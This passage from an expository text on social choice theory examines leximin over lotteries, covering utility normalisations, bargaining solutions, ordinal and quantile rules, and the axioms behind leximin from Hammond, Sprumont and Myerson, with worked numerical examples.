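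The group can't tell from the agents' preferences whether full health is equally good for everybody, so it has to decide that on other grounds. It also can't avoid the problem by replacing utilities with something easier to measure, such as income. Suppose the group can either give everyone 40 euros for certain or toss a single coin that pays everyone 100 euros or nothing. The toss has the higher expected income, so leximin on expected incomes would select it, even if everyone dislikes risk enough to prefer the 40 euros.

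Many decisions also lack suitable reference points. For example, nobody knows which two conditions would put club members' feelings about Tuesdays and Thursdays on a common scale. In *On relative egalitarianism*, Sprumont (2012) considers such choices, where the outcomes have no particular structure. Because there is no natural reference point outside the available outcomes, he takes each agent's reference points from among them.

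### Each agent's best and worst available outcomes

The 0–1 normalisation gives each agent's worst available outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If *u* is the agent's original utility from an outcome, the new one is

(*u* − worst)/(best − worst).

In the example, agent 2's utilities become 0 and 1 in all three rows of the table, so leximin always selects the fair coin.

The group can calculate these numbers from each agent's preferences over lotteries alone. Sprumont calls leximin on these utilities relative egalitarianism, and derives both the scale and the use of leximin from axioms. The formula would divide by zero for an agent who finds every outcome equally good, so Sprumont gives such an agent a utility of 1 from every lottery. This has no effect on how leximin ranks the lotteries.

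He traces the idea to Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 solution to two-person bargaining, which is the efficient point at which each person gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Leximin with the 0–1 normalisation also equalises these fractions when there are two agents. If one agent had a smaller fraction, moving a little probability to that agent's best outcome would raise the lowest utility.

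Kalai and Smorodinsky were interested in what happens when the group gains an extra option. Suppose the outcomes are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). Leximin and the Nash rule both select the third. If an outcome worth (0.6, 1) is added, each agent's best and worst utilities stay the same, but the Nash rule switches to the new outcome and agent 1 falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Leximin instead gives the new outcome a probability of 5/7 and agent 1's favourite 2/7, which raises both agents to about 0.71. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an expansion that leaves both agents' best and worst utilities unchanged never hurts either agent.

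With three or more agents, the point where everyone has the same fraction may be inefficient. In the earlier three-agent example, with outcomes worth (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), that point gives agent 3 only 1/2 instead of 1. Haruo Imai extended the solution to any number of people in 1983 by applying leximin to the fractions, which gives (1/2, 1/2, 1) in this example.

The protection against losing from a new option doesn't hold under this extension. If the three agents can also choose an outcome worth (0.6, 0.6, 0), everyone's best and worst utilities stay the same, but leximin gives each of them an expected utility of about 0.55. Agents 1 and 2 gain about 0.05 each, and agent 3 loses about 0.45.

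Sprumont reports a more basic objection to the bargaining framework, which the economist John Roemer raised in 1986. A set of feasible utilities can expand because the group has more resources or because people's preferences have changed. If their preferences have changed, it makes little sense to require that everyone's utility be at least as high as before. This is one reason later work, including Sprumont's, starts from outcomes and preferences instead of sets of utilities.

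### Outcomes that nobody would choose

Because the 0–1 normalisation depends on which outcomes are available, adding one that nobody would choose can change the group's decision. Suppose *a* is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and *b* is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, so the group tosses a fair coin. Now add an outcome *c* worth 0 to Ana and −1 to Ben, so that both prefer *a* to *c*. Renormalising raises Ben's utility for *a* from 0 to 1/2 and leaves Ana's utilities unchanged, so the group now chooses *a* with probability 2/3 and *b* with probability 1/3.

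Ben's scale now starts at *c*, so his normalised utility from *a* rises from 0 to 1/2. If *a* has probability *p*, Ana's expected utility is *p* and Ben's is *p*/2 + (1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 2/3, so Ben's chance of getting *b* falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If *c* were worth −9 to him, his normalised utility from *a* would be 0.9 and his chance of *b* would fall to 1/11. The worse *c* is for Ben, the smaller his chance of getting *b*, even though the group would never have chosen *c*.

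The utilitarian and Nash rules do no better on this scale, since both select *a* for certain with *c* at −1. The problem comes from the normalisation, not from leximin.

The group could remove *c* before calculating the scale, because everyone prefers *a*. But if Ana liked *c* slightly more than *a*, the group would no longer have that reason to remove it, and Ben's chance of *b* would still be about 1/3. Sprumont says the set should include only outcomes that are feasible and ethically acceptable, which would rule out some terrible ones. Deciding which outcomes are acceptable is itself an ethical question, and whoever lists the options influences the result.

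He also thinks some dependence on the available outcomes is desirable. Suppose agent 1 prefers *a* to *b* and agent 2 prefers *b* to *a*. If a third outcome becomes available that agent 1 ranks last and agent 2 ranks first, *b* becomes a compromise between two extremes, and he thinks the group should rank it above *a*.

He rules out any effect from a new outcome that no agent finds better than their previous best or worse than their previous worst. He calls this restriction "somewhat ad hoc" and says its main justification is practical convenience. Without it, other scales are possible. For instance, an agent's score for a lottery could be the proportion of all lotteries that the agent considers no better. If three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, an even chance of the last two has a normalised utility of 0.25 but a score of 0.125 on this scale. Both scales represent the same preferences,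 but leximin can select different lotteries under them.

### People who hardly care

The 0–1 normalisation gives every agent the same range, however much is at stake for them. Suppose a town has to send lorries along one of two roads at night. Lorries on the first road would spoil Ana's view, and lorries on the second would keep Ben awake. After normalisation, each person has utility 0 from the road that affects them and 1 from the other, so leximin selects a fair coin toss between the roads.

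On a scale of overall well-being, Ana might be at 1 and Ben at 0.2 if she is spared, and Ana at 0.9 and Ben at 1 if he is spared. Leximin would then spare Ben with probability 8/9. It would still spare Ana with probability 1/9 because Ben, once he can sleep, is slightly better off than she is without her view. The 0–1 normalisation discards the fact that his loss is eight times hers.

Normalising utilities also changes what it means to be worst off. A rich person who misses out on a luxury and a poor person who misses out on medicine can both have a normalised utility of 0. Leximin then gives priority to whoever is furthest from their own best available outcome, who may otherwise be doing very well. Someone who supports leximin because they think the badly off should come first has little reason to accept this scale.

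The normalisation is easier to defend when a group should not judge how much its members care. In a club, for example, members may prefer a rule that gives everyone an equal say to a debate about whose evening matters more. The normalisation also stops an agent from gaining by halving all the utilities they report, although other kinds of misreporting remain possible.

### Gains over a fallback

Bargaining theory usually sets each person's zero at what that person would get without an agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between *a*, worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and *b*, worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Without an agreement, Ana would get 0.4 and Ben 0. If *a* has probability *p*, Ana's expected gain is *p* − 0.4 and Ben's is 1 − *p*. Leximin on these gains sets *p* at 0.7, which gives each an expected gain of 0.3.

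This still assumes that Ana's and Ben's gains are in the same unit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides each person's gain by the most they could gain without leaving the other below the fallback. Here that maximum is 0.6 for both, so the lottery stays the same. Multiplying either person's utilities by a constant no longer has any effect.

The fallback scale depends on the alternatives to agreement rather than the worst outcome on the list, so adding a terrible outcome that nobody would accept doesn't change it. But the scale preserves people's starting advantages. Ana's chance of getting *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 only because she can manage better without Ben. That may be reasonable if her fallback is something she is entitled to, such as her own savings, but it's much less attractive if Ben's fallback is low because he is poor.

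Sprumont points out that John Nash meant his 1950 bargaining solution to describe the likely result when rational people negotiate, and that part of the literature only later treated such solutions as fair ways to arbitrate. A fair arbitrator may want to ignore bargaining power, although a good prediction has to reflect it.

### Reducing utilities to likes and dislikes

With like-or-dislike preferences, each agent's utilities are already on the 0–1 scale, which treats mild and strong likes the same. One advantage of this version of the scale is that, if agents judge each outcome separately, adding a terrible outcome doesn't raise the utility of a disliked one from 0 to 1/2.

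A two-level scale is simple, but people whose real preferences have more levels must decide which outcomes are good enough to list as liked, and leximin's result depends on that decision. Suppose Ana and Ben have different favourite outcomes. Each gets utility 1 from their own favourite, 0 from the other's, and 0.6 from a compromise. If both list the compromise as liked, leximin selects it. If neither does, leximin selects a coin toss between their favourites, which gives each an expected utility of only 0.5.

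### When only rankings are known

People can often rank outcomes without being able to say how much better one is than another. A group could turn the rankings into scores and apply leximin to those. In *Portioning using ordinal preferences*, Airiau, Aziz and colleagues (2023) study rules of this kind for dividing a budget. In their example, five employees choose how to split their company's donation between charities *a* to *e*. Three rank the charities *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*. Ingrid ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and John ranks them *c*, *a*, *e*, *d*, *b*.

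The leximin division depends on how many points each position is worth.

| Points from first place to last | Leximin division of the donation |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | one third each to *a*, *c* and *e* |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 40% to *b* and 60% to *c* |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | any split between *c* and *d* |

Under the second set of points, known as Borda scores, *b* gets 40 per cent because four of the five employees rank it second, but it gets nothing when only first places count. Under the last set, the company may give everything to *d*, although all five employees rank *c* above it. Using any of these sets means assuming that a second choice, for example, is worth the same to everyone, and nothing in the rankings supports one set over another.

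Aziz and Stursberg (2014), in *A Generalization of Probabilistic Serial to Randomized Social Choice*, do not use points. In their Egalitarian Simultaneous Reservation rule, all agents start reserving probability for their favourite outcomes at the same steady rate. A reservation sets a minimum for the total probability of those outcomes. Agents who want the same outcomes share one reservation, which grows at the same rate however many agents share it. When no lottery could raise a reservation's minimum and still meet all the other reservations, the agents who share it move to their next-best outcomes and start from zero.

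Suppose agent 1 ranks *a* first and *b* second, agent 2 ties *b* and *d* for first, and agent 3 ranks *c* first. Each agent's reservation grows to 1/3, at which point all the probability is reserved. Agent 2's third could still go to either *b* or *d*. Agent 1 now starts reserving *b*, and can continue until *b* has the whole third, because agent 2 is indifferent between *b* and *d*. The final lottery gives *a*, *b* and *c* a probability of 1/3 each.

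Aziz and Stursberg prove that this rule is the same as leximin when each person either likes or dislikes each outcome. When the outcomes are assignments of one object to each person, the rule reduces to the method in which agents "eat" their favourite objects at equal speed. *The Vigilant Eating Rule* (2020) notes that the rule also works when only some assignments are permitted, since the group can list those as the outcomes.

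If nobody is indifferent between any two outcomes, the rule gives equal probability to every outcome that somebody ranks first. In the charity example, it gives a third each to *a*, *c* and *e*, which is also the result of awarding one point for first place. Second choices have no influence, because the first round of reservations uses up all the probability. Aziz and Stursberg concede that one may find the rule "too egalitarian" for voting, since it gives any minority as much weight as the majority.

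Ignoring second choices can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose Ana ranks *a* first, *c* second and *b* last, while Ben ranks *b* first, *c* second and *a* last. The reservation rule tosses a coin between *a* and *b*. If *c* is worth 0.9 to each of them, both would rather have *c*, but if it is worth 0.1, both would rather toss the coin. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot choose the option they prefer in each. The reservation rule guarantees a weaker kind of efficiency, meaning that no other lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone under all the utilities that fit the rankings.

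Bogomolnaia (2018), in *The most ordinally egalitarian of random voting rules*, showed that the reservation rule is the only rule that always selects a leximin-best list of probabilities. This single list contains, for every agent, the probability of getting a first choice, the probability of getting a first or second choice, and so on down the ranking, with tied outcomes counted as one position. Bogomolnaia (2015), in *Random assignment*, had already proved the corresponding result for the eating method.

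For Ana and Ben's coin toss, each agent's probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. If the group chooses *c*, each has 0, 1 and 1. Sorted from lowest to highest, the combined lists are

(1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1) for the coin and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) for *c*.

Leximin ranks the coin higher because *c* gives neither agent any chance of a first choice, and a guaranteed second choice can't make up for that. So the rule doesn't require information about how strongly anyone prefers one outcome to another, but it still compares people by treating Ana's chance of her first choice as equal in importance to Ben's chance of his.

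### Quantiles instead of expectations

Another way to avoid utilities is to change how each agent evaluates a lottery. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* gives each agent a number *h* that is at least 0 and less than 1. The agent ignores the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of *h*, and judges the lottery by the worst outcome that remains. More exactly, this is the worst outcome for which the probability of getting a result that bad or worse is more than *h*.

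Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and a lottery gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The agent judges the lottery as if it were *c* when *h* = 0, *b* when *h* = 1/2, and *a* when *h* = 3/4. A higher *h* therefore describes an agent more willing to overlook bad results. Multiplying utilities or adding a constant can't affect the evaluation.

This approach gives up the gradual trade-offs that make lotteries useful under leximin, because a tiny difference in *h* can decide whether a lottery is inefficient or as good as possible for everyone. If Ana and Ben both have an *h* below 1/2, each judges a fair coin as if it were certain to select the other's favourite. Giving Ana her favourite is then better for her and no worse for Ben, so the coin is inefficient. If both have an *h* of 1/2 or more, each judges the coin as if it were certain to select their own favourite,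 so no alternative is better for either of them.

The same thing happens with more outcomes. With three outcomes, if every agent's *h* is below 1/3, no lottery is better for anyone than choosing that lottery's most likely outcome for certain. If every agent's *h* is at least 2/3, giving each outcome a probability of 1/3 satisfies everyone completely.

We also can't tell from quantiles who is worse off. If Ana judges a lottery by her second choice and Ben judges it by his third, leximin could give Ben priority only if the group assumed that a third choice is worse for him than a second choice is for her. For assigning one item to each person, *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* instead uses standards that involve one person's ranking at a time. One is that each person should do at least as well as if all the items were assigned at random with equal chances.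 Another, envy-freeness, is that nobody should prefer another person's chances to their own.

These standards need no common scale, but they can't always replace one. Suppose two people prefer the same one of two items and have the same *h* below 1/2. If each has an equal chance of getting either item, neither envies the other, but both judge the lottery as if they were certain to get the worse item. Giving one of them the better item outright would help that person without hurting the other, so the equal lottery is inefficient. But every efficient lottery leaves one of them envious, and the standard doesn't determine which one.

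## Which principles single out leximin?

Leximin is the only ranking of utility vectors that satisfies the Pareto principle, anonymity and a condition called Hammond equity. Few people object to the first two, so the case for leximin depends mostly on the third. Other theorems start from different conditions, some of which deal with chance directly.

### The worse-off of two people

The economist Peter Hammond published the condition in 1976. It concerns a conflict between two agents when everyone else gets the same utility either way. If one of the two is worse off than the other whatever the group decides, that agent's preference should prevail. In symbols, if

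*v*ᵢ < *u*ᵢ < *u*ⱼ < *v*ⱼ

and all other entries are the same in both vectors, then *u* is better than *v*. For example, (0.21, 0.22) ranks above (0.2, 1), although agent 1 gains only 0.01 and agent 2 loses 0.78.

The Pigou–Dalton principle is a milder condition. As Endriss defines it, a transfer between two agents never makes things worse if it makes them more equal and leaves their total utility unchanged. Moving from (0.2, 1) to (0.3, 0.9) is such a transfer. The utilitarian criterion ranks the two vectors equal, and the Nash criterion ranks the second higher, so both satisfy the principle. Hammond equity drops the requirement that the total stay the same, so the better-off agent may lose any amount for any gain to the worse-off agent, as long as their positions don't reverse.

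The condition covers only two-person conflicts, but together with the Pareto principle and anonymity it settles every comparison. Take (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9). Leximin ranks the first higher, and the three conditions force the same answer:

1. Starting from (0.2, 0.8, 0.9), raise agent 1 to 0.23 and lower agent 2 to 0.4. By Hammond equity, (0.23, 0.4, 0.9) is better.
2. Raise agent 1 to 0.26 and lower agent 3 to 0.5. By Hammond equity again, (0.26, 0.4, 0.5) is better still.
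3. Raise agent 1 to 0.3. By the Pareto principle, (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) is better than that.

The same method works for any two vectors that leximin doesn't rank equal. We first sort both, which anonymity allows. The agent at the first difference then rises in small steps, and at each step one better-off agent falls to the level they have in the other vector. The steps can be as small as we like, so they all fit however many agents have to fall. The argument also works with Hammond's original condition, which requires only that *u* be at least as good as *v*, because the last step is a strict improvement.

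d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, state the theorem in this form and credit the argument to Hammond, who in turn acknowledged a debt to Steven Strasnick. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, generalised the step from two people to many. If a group follows leximin whenever all but two people are indifferent, it must follow leximin in every other case too. This result assumes that people's utilities can take any pattern, and that the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities people get from those two.

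That makes the two-person condition much stronger than it looks. Someone might accept it with one poor person and one rich person in mind, without noticing that applying it repeatedly lets the poor person prevail against any number of others. d'Aspremont and Gevers make the same point, and say that the "full force of its extremism" appears only in these conflicts involving more people.

### Comparing levels or comparing gains

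A group can also derive Hammond equity instead of assuming it. d'Aspremont and Gevers start by supposing that the group can tell who is better off than whom, but not whether one person's gain is larger than another's. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities should then never change the group's ranking.

They combine this with separability, the condition that people who are equally well off under two options shouldn't affect how those options rank. Maximin violates separability. In an example from Endriss, maximin ranks (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) equal, but if the first person has 11 instead of 1 in both, it ranks (11, 7, 8) above (11, 3, 5). Leximin ranks the vector with 7 and 8 higher in both cases.

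In one conflict between two agents, the group can move from (0.2, 1) to (0.21, 0.22). In another conflict between the same agents, it can move from (0.2, 1) to (0.9, 0.95). The second move seems far easier to justify, since agent 1 gains 0.7 and agent 2 loses only 0.05. But an increasing function that leaves 0.2 and 1 unchanged, and takes 0.21 to 0.9 and 0.22 to 0.95, turns the first conflict into the second. The group must therefore decide both the same way.

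The rule can't treat these conflicts as ties either. If (0.21, 0.22) tied with (0.2, 1), then by the same reasoning (0.205, 0.22) would also tie with (0.2, 1). Then (0.21, 0.22) and (0.205, 0.22) would tie with each other, which the Pareto principle rules out. So either the worse-off agent wins every such conflict or the better-off agent does. If the better-off agent always wins, the result is leximax, which compares the highest entries first. Adding a minimal condition that excludes leximax leaves only leximin.

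The outcome changes if the group can compare gains but not levels. Where each person's zero lies then makes no difference, so to rank (1, 4) and (2, 3), we can subtract 1 from both of the first person's utilities and 3 from both of the second's. That leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which tie by anonymity. D'Aspremont and Gevers use a similar argument, adapted from John Milnor, to show that any two vectors with the same sum tie. The Pareto principle then gives the utilitarian ranking.

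| What the group can compare between people | What the conditions leave |
|---|---|
| Nothing | One person decides everything |
| Gains, but not levels | The sum of utilities |
| Levels, but not gains | Leximin |
| Both | Leximin, or the sum of utilities with some way of breaking ties |

All four rows include the Pareto principle and the requirement that the ranking of two options depend only on the utilities from those two. The last three also include anonymity, and the last two add separability and a condition that excludes leximax. The first row is a version of Arrow's theorem. The last is a result for three or more people that Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers published in 1978.

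For lotteries, the last row matters most. A group that averages utilities over outcomes already uses the sizes of each agent's gains and losses, and once it has put everyone on a common scale, it can compare those sizes between agents too. So it can't defend leximin by claiming that it can't tell whether a change of 0.78 for one agent is larger than a change of 0.01 for another. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubted the restriction to levels. They thought that once a group allows comparisons between people, the only natural assumption is to allow comparisons of both levels and gains and losses.

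The Nash rule doesn't appear in the last row because its ranking can change when everyone's utility rises by the same amount. It ranks (0.4, 0.45) above (0.2, 0.8), since the products are 0.18 and 0.16. If we add 1 to every entry, the products become 2.03 and 2.16, and the ranking reverses. A group has no reason to object to this reversal if it considers zero a meaningful point on the scale, as it might when utilities are chances of a liked outcome.

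Adding continuity would leave only the sum of the two remaining candidates, and adding Hammond equity would leave only leximin. One could also weaken separability. Sakamoto (2024), in *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism*, replaces it with a condition about positions in the sorted list. This allows a larger family of rankings, including leximin and weighted sums in which each position has its own weight.

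Suppose we rank options for three agents by a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with weight 3 on the lowest, 2 on the middle and 1 on the highest. This ranking gives priority to the worse-off without making that priority absolute. However, how it ranks two options can depend on the utility of an agent who is equally well off under both. If the third agent has 0, giving the other two (2, 2.4) scores higher than giving them (1, 4), by 6.4 to 6. If the third agent has 10, (1, 4) scores higher, by 21 to 20.8.

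### From outcomes to lotteries

These arguments don't involve chance. The entries of a vector could be incomes, or utilities after a coin has landed, and the same conditions would then lead to leximin on incomes or on those final utilities. Deriving leximin on expected utilities requires the further principle that the group should be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are.

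Suppose the group ranks sure outcomes by leximin. A coin toss that gives Ana and Ben expected utilities of 0.5 each is as good for each of them as a sure outcome worth 0.5 to both. By the new principle, the two options are also equally good for the group, so the coin toss ranks above a sure outcome worth 0.4 to Ana and 0.9 to Ben. If we can match every lottery with a sure outcome in this way, the group must rank all lotteries by leximin on expected utilities.

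The new principle is part of the ex ante Pareto principle, which Fleurbaey disputes when the members agree only because they don't know who will lose. His objection therefore applies only to the extension of Hammond's argument to lotteries, not to the original argument.

### Sprumont's five axioms

Sprumont works with lotteries from the start. He proves that leximin on expected utilities, under the 0–1 normalisation, is the only ranking that satisfies his five axioms. For each axiom, he also gives a different ranking that satisfies the other four.

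| Axiom | What it requires | A ranking that violates only this axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto principle | If a lottery is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and it is better if someone strictly prefers it | Every lottery ties |
| Anonymity | It doesn't matter which agent has which preferences | Agent 1's preference decides, then agent 2's if agent 1 is indifferent, and so on |
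| Separability | Agents who are indifferent between two lotteries don't affect how those two rank | The lowest normalised utility decides, and the sum breaks ties |
| Independence of Inessential Expansions | A new outcome doesn't affect how the old lotteries rank if it is within every agent's existing range from worst to best | Leximin, with each agent's score for a lottery equal to the share of lotteries the agent finds no better |
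| Preference for Compromise | A compromise between two lotteries is at least as good as whichever of them the group ranks lower | The sum of normalised utilities |

Independence of Inessential Expansions determines the scale. Suppose we add a copy of each outcome that everyone finds exactly as good as the original. The copies are within everyone's range, so the original lotteries rank as before, and by the Pareto principle lotteries over the copies must rank the same way. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on what outcomes are called. Sprumont extends this reasoning to show that only normalised expected utilities matter, using Separability to deal with agents who are indifferent between all outcomes.

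So the whole choice of scale depends on the axiom that Sprumont defends mainly as convenient, without claiming "compelling ethical reasons" for it.

Sprumont also considers a weaker axiom that would be easier to defend. It covers only new outcomes that everyone finds exactly as good as some lottery already available. With two agents, this axiom and the other four don't single out leximin, because a strange procedure also satisfies them. A group could find the lottery that the Nash rule selects, raise each agent's normalised utility to the power of that agent's normalised utility from that lottery, and apply leximin to the results. If the outcomes are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1), this procedure selects a lottery worth about (0.61, 0.78), whereas leximin on the normalised utilities gives each agent 2/3. Sprumont leaves open whether the weaker axiom would be enough for three or more agents.

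### How poor a compromise can be

Preference for Compromise has most of the effect of Hammond equity, although it doesn't depend on who is worse off. It applies when every agent strictly prefers one of two lotteries, *a* and *b*, but they disagree about which. A third lottery, *c*, is a compromise if each agent finds it strictly better than the one they like less, and no better than the one they like more. Under the axiom, the group should then rank *c* at least as high as *a* or at least as high as *b*.

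Suppose lottery *a* gives two agents normalised utilities of (1, 0.01) and lottery *b* gives them (0.01, 1). A lottery that gives (0.02, 0.02) is a compromise, because each agent gets slightly more than from their less preferred of *a* and *b*. Anonymity and the irrelevance of names together make *a* and *b* tie, so the group must rank the compromise at least as high as both. Sprumont shows that the five axioms together make it strictly better. The utilitarian and Nash criteria both rank it lower, since its sum is 0.04 against 1.01 and its product is 0.0004 against 0.01.

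Ana and Ben would never have to accept this compromise, because a fair coin between *a* and *b* gives each of them 0.505. But the axiom still affects decisions, since such comparisons combine into others that are harder to avoid. With three agents, they are enough to show that (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) is at least as good as (0.2, 0.9, 0.9):

1. By anonymity, (0.9, 0.2, 0.9) ties with (0.2, 0.9, 0.9), and by the Pareto principle (0.2, 0.9, 0.91) is better than both. A compromise between (0.9, 0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.91) is (0.25, 0.25, 0.91), which must therefore be at least as good as (0.2, 0.9, 0.9).
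2. By anonymity again, (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) ties with (0.2, 0.9, 0.9). A compromise between (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.91) is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), so it too must be at least as good as (0.2, 0.9, 0.9).

The move to (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) takes 0.6 from each of two agents so that a third can gain 0.1. If the last step uses (0.29, 0.29, 0.29) instead, the Pareto principle then makes (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) strictly better. Sprumont uses a longer version of this argument to prove that a profile with a higher lowest expected utility is always better.

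Separability is needed only when the lowest entries are tied. For example, leximin ranks (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) above (0.2, 0.4, 1), though the lowest entry in both is 0.2. The first agent is indifferent between the two, so Separability lets us replace that agent's 0.2 with 1 in both vectors. The lowest entries are then 0.5 and 0.4, so the first vector ranks higher.

Sprumont motivates Preference for Compromise with Diamond's idea that tossing a coin can be fairer than simply choosing a winner. But that idea supports a much weaker axiom, which requires only that a lottery between *a* and *b* be at least as good as the worse of the two. The utilitarian, Nash and leximin criteria all satisfy this weaker axiom, so it can't single out leximin. They differ in how they treat compromises like (0.02, 0.02), which don't need to involve chance. Sprumont acknowledges that his axiom goes beyond Diamond's idea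 and that a compromise may be a "very poor" one.

A natural repair would be to count *c* as a compromise only if it gives every agent at least the average of what they get from *a* and *b*. Such a lottery is at least as good for everyone as a fair coin toss between *a* and *b*, so the utilitarian and Nash criteria would satisfy this version too. Someone who accepts leximin because of Sprumont's theorem has to believe that even a compromise that gives some agents less than this average is an improvement.

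In 1999, Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived a rival criterion, the sum of normalised utilities, from anonymity and several weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They assumed that the group's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, as each agent's does. Sprumont has to drop this assumption because leximin violates it.

### Deciding before or after the uncertainty resolves

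Both approaches so far produce a ranking. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) asks only which utility vector a group should choose from each feasible set, and whether that choice should depend on when the group makes it.

Suppose Ana and Ben are planning an event, and there is an even chance of rain. If it rains, they have only one option, worth 0.5 to Ana and 1 to Ben. If it stays dry, they can choose Ana's favourite, worth (1, 0), Ben's favourite, worth (0, 1), or any lottery over these two options. They can decide once they know the weather, or agree now on what to do in each case.

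If they wait, leximin gives them (0.5, 1) in the rain and a fair coin, worth (0.5, 0.5), in dry weather. Their expected utilities today are the averages, (0.5, 0.75). If they decide now, Ben's high utility in the rain counts too, so leximin selects Ana's favourite with probability 3/4 in dry weather, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.625. Ana therefore wants to decide now and Ben wants to wait.

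Write *F*(*S*) for the vector a rule selects from a feasible set *S*. If the group will face *S* with probability *λ* and *T* otherwise, a plan made in advance can reach any vector that averages one from *S* and one from *T* with these weights. Call the set of those averages *λS* + (1 − *λ*)*T*. Linearity requires that

*F*(*λS* + (1 − *λ*)*T*) = *λF*(*S*) + (1 − *λ*)*F*(*T*),

so that deciding early and deciding late give everyone the same expected utility. Concavity replaces the equals sign with "at least as large for every agent". It allows the timing to matter, but nobody may lose by deciding early, so nobody has a reason to ask for a delay.

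Myerson proves that any linear rule that always selects a Pareto efficient vector must be utilitarian, possibly with different weights for different people. To see why, suppose that in one situation Ana could give up 0.1 units of utility to raise Ben's by 0.2, and in another Ben could give up 0.1 to raise Ana's by 0.2. Refusing each sacrifice may be efficient in its own situation, but if the two situations are equally likely, a plan to make both sacrifices raises each person's expected utility by 0.05. Separate decisions can add up to an efficient plan only if they trade Ana's utility against Ben's at the same rate in every situation, as they do when the rule maximises a weighted sum of utilities.

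The conclusion resembles Harsanyi's, but the argument requires only that the timing of decisions make no difference, not that the group have a ranking of lotteries that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with concavity and adds independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here requires the group's choice to stay the same when other options are removed. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules then remain.

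### Why Myerson's egalitarian rule isn't leximin

If the egalitarian rule treats everyone alike, it gives every agent the same utility, as high as possible. Some authors use "egalitarian" to mean leximin, which is a different rule. Myerson assumes that if a utility vector is feasible, so is any vector that gives people less. The equal vector is therefore always feasible, and it gives everyone the lowest utility in the leximin vector. In the earlier example where leximin selects (1/2, 1/2, 1), the egalitarian rule selects (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). This vector is efficient only in the weak sense that no other feasible vector is better for everybody.

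The egalitarian rule satisfies concavity because it wastes utility. If it gives everyone *s* in one situation and *t* in the other, a plan made in advance can always give everyone the average of the two, and possibly more. Leximin lets Ben keep his extra 0.5 when it rains, so he can lose when the group plans ahead.

| Rule | Rain | Dry | Expected utilities if they wait | Expected utilities if they decide now |
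|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.75) | (0.625, 0.625) |
| Nash | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.75) | (0.625, 0.625) |
| Egalitarian | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.625, 0.625) |

Nobody has a good reason to lower Ben's utility on a rainy day when this doesn't help Ana. The example therefore counts against concavity as much as against leximin. But it also shows that a group using leximin must agree on when to decide, and its members may disagree about that for selfish reasons. The repeated-toss objection raised the same problem.

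The theorem supports leximin indirectly, and only when leximin gives every agent the same utility. For example, when five agents like only *a* and a sixth likes only *b*, both rules give everyone 1/2. Even then, concavity also allows the utilitarian rule, so the group needs another reason to prefer equality. The theorem also doesn't apply to leximin with the 0–1 normalisation, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives because its scale can depend on outcomes that nobody would choose.

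Of the three approaches, only Myerson's starts from conditions about chance itself, and it doesn't lead to leximin. Hammond's argument is about inequality of any kind and involves chance only through the condition that the group is indifferent between lotteries whenever all its members are. Sprumont's axioms apply to lotteries from the start, and he uses lotteries to measure utility, but his theorem prioritizes the worst-off because of a view about compromise that would be just as controversial without lotteries.

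## Should the number of people on each side count?

When agents either like or dislike each outcome, leximin gives each of *n* agents a liked outcome with probability at least 1/*n*. If we pick one liked outcome for each agent and draw one of the picks with equal chances, everyone gets at least this much. Leximin makes the lowest expected utility as high as possible, so it must also give everyone at least 1/*n*. Aziz and colleagues call this guarantee individual fair share, because each agent does at least as well as if they controlled one *n*th of the decision.

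No rule can always guarantee each of *n* agents more than a 1/*n* chance of an outcome they like, because if each agent likes only one outcome and nobody else likes it, their chances cannot add up to more than one. But leximin often gives more. If some set of *k* outcomes includes one that each agent likes, leximin gives everyone at least 1/*k*, because an equal draw among those *k* would. In the five-member club, every member can attend on at least one of Monday and Thursday, so each gets at least 1/2. The 1/*n* guarantee also holds for other preferences under the 0–1 normalisation, with each agent's favourite in place of a liked outcome. No efficient rule that offers this guarantee is strategyproof.

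### Why an identical voter changes nothing

Leximin protects individuals but gives a large group no more than it gives one person. When five agents like only *a* and a sixth likes only *b*, leximin gives each outcome probability 1/2. Its choice stays the same if someone joins whose preferences are identical to an existing agent's, a property Aziz and colleagues call clone invariance.

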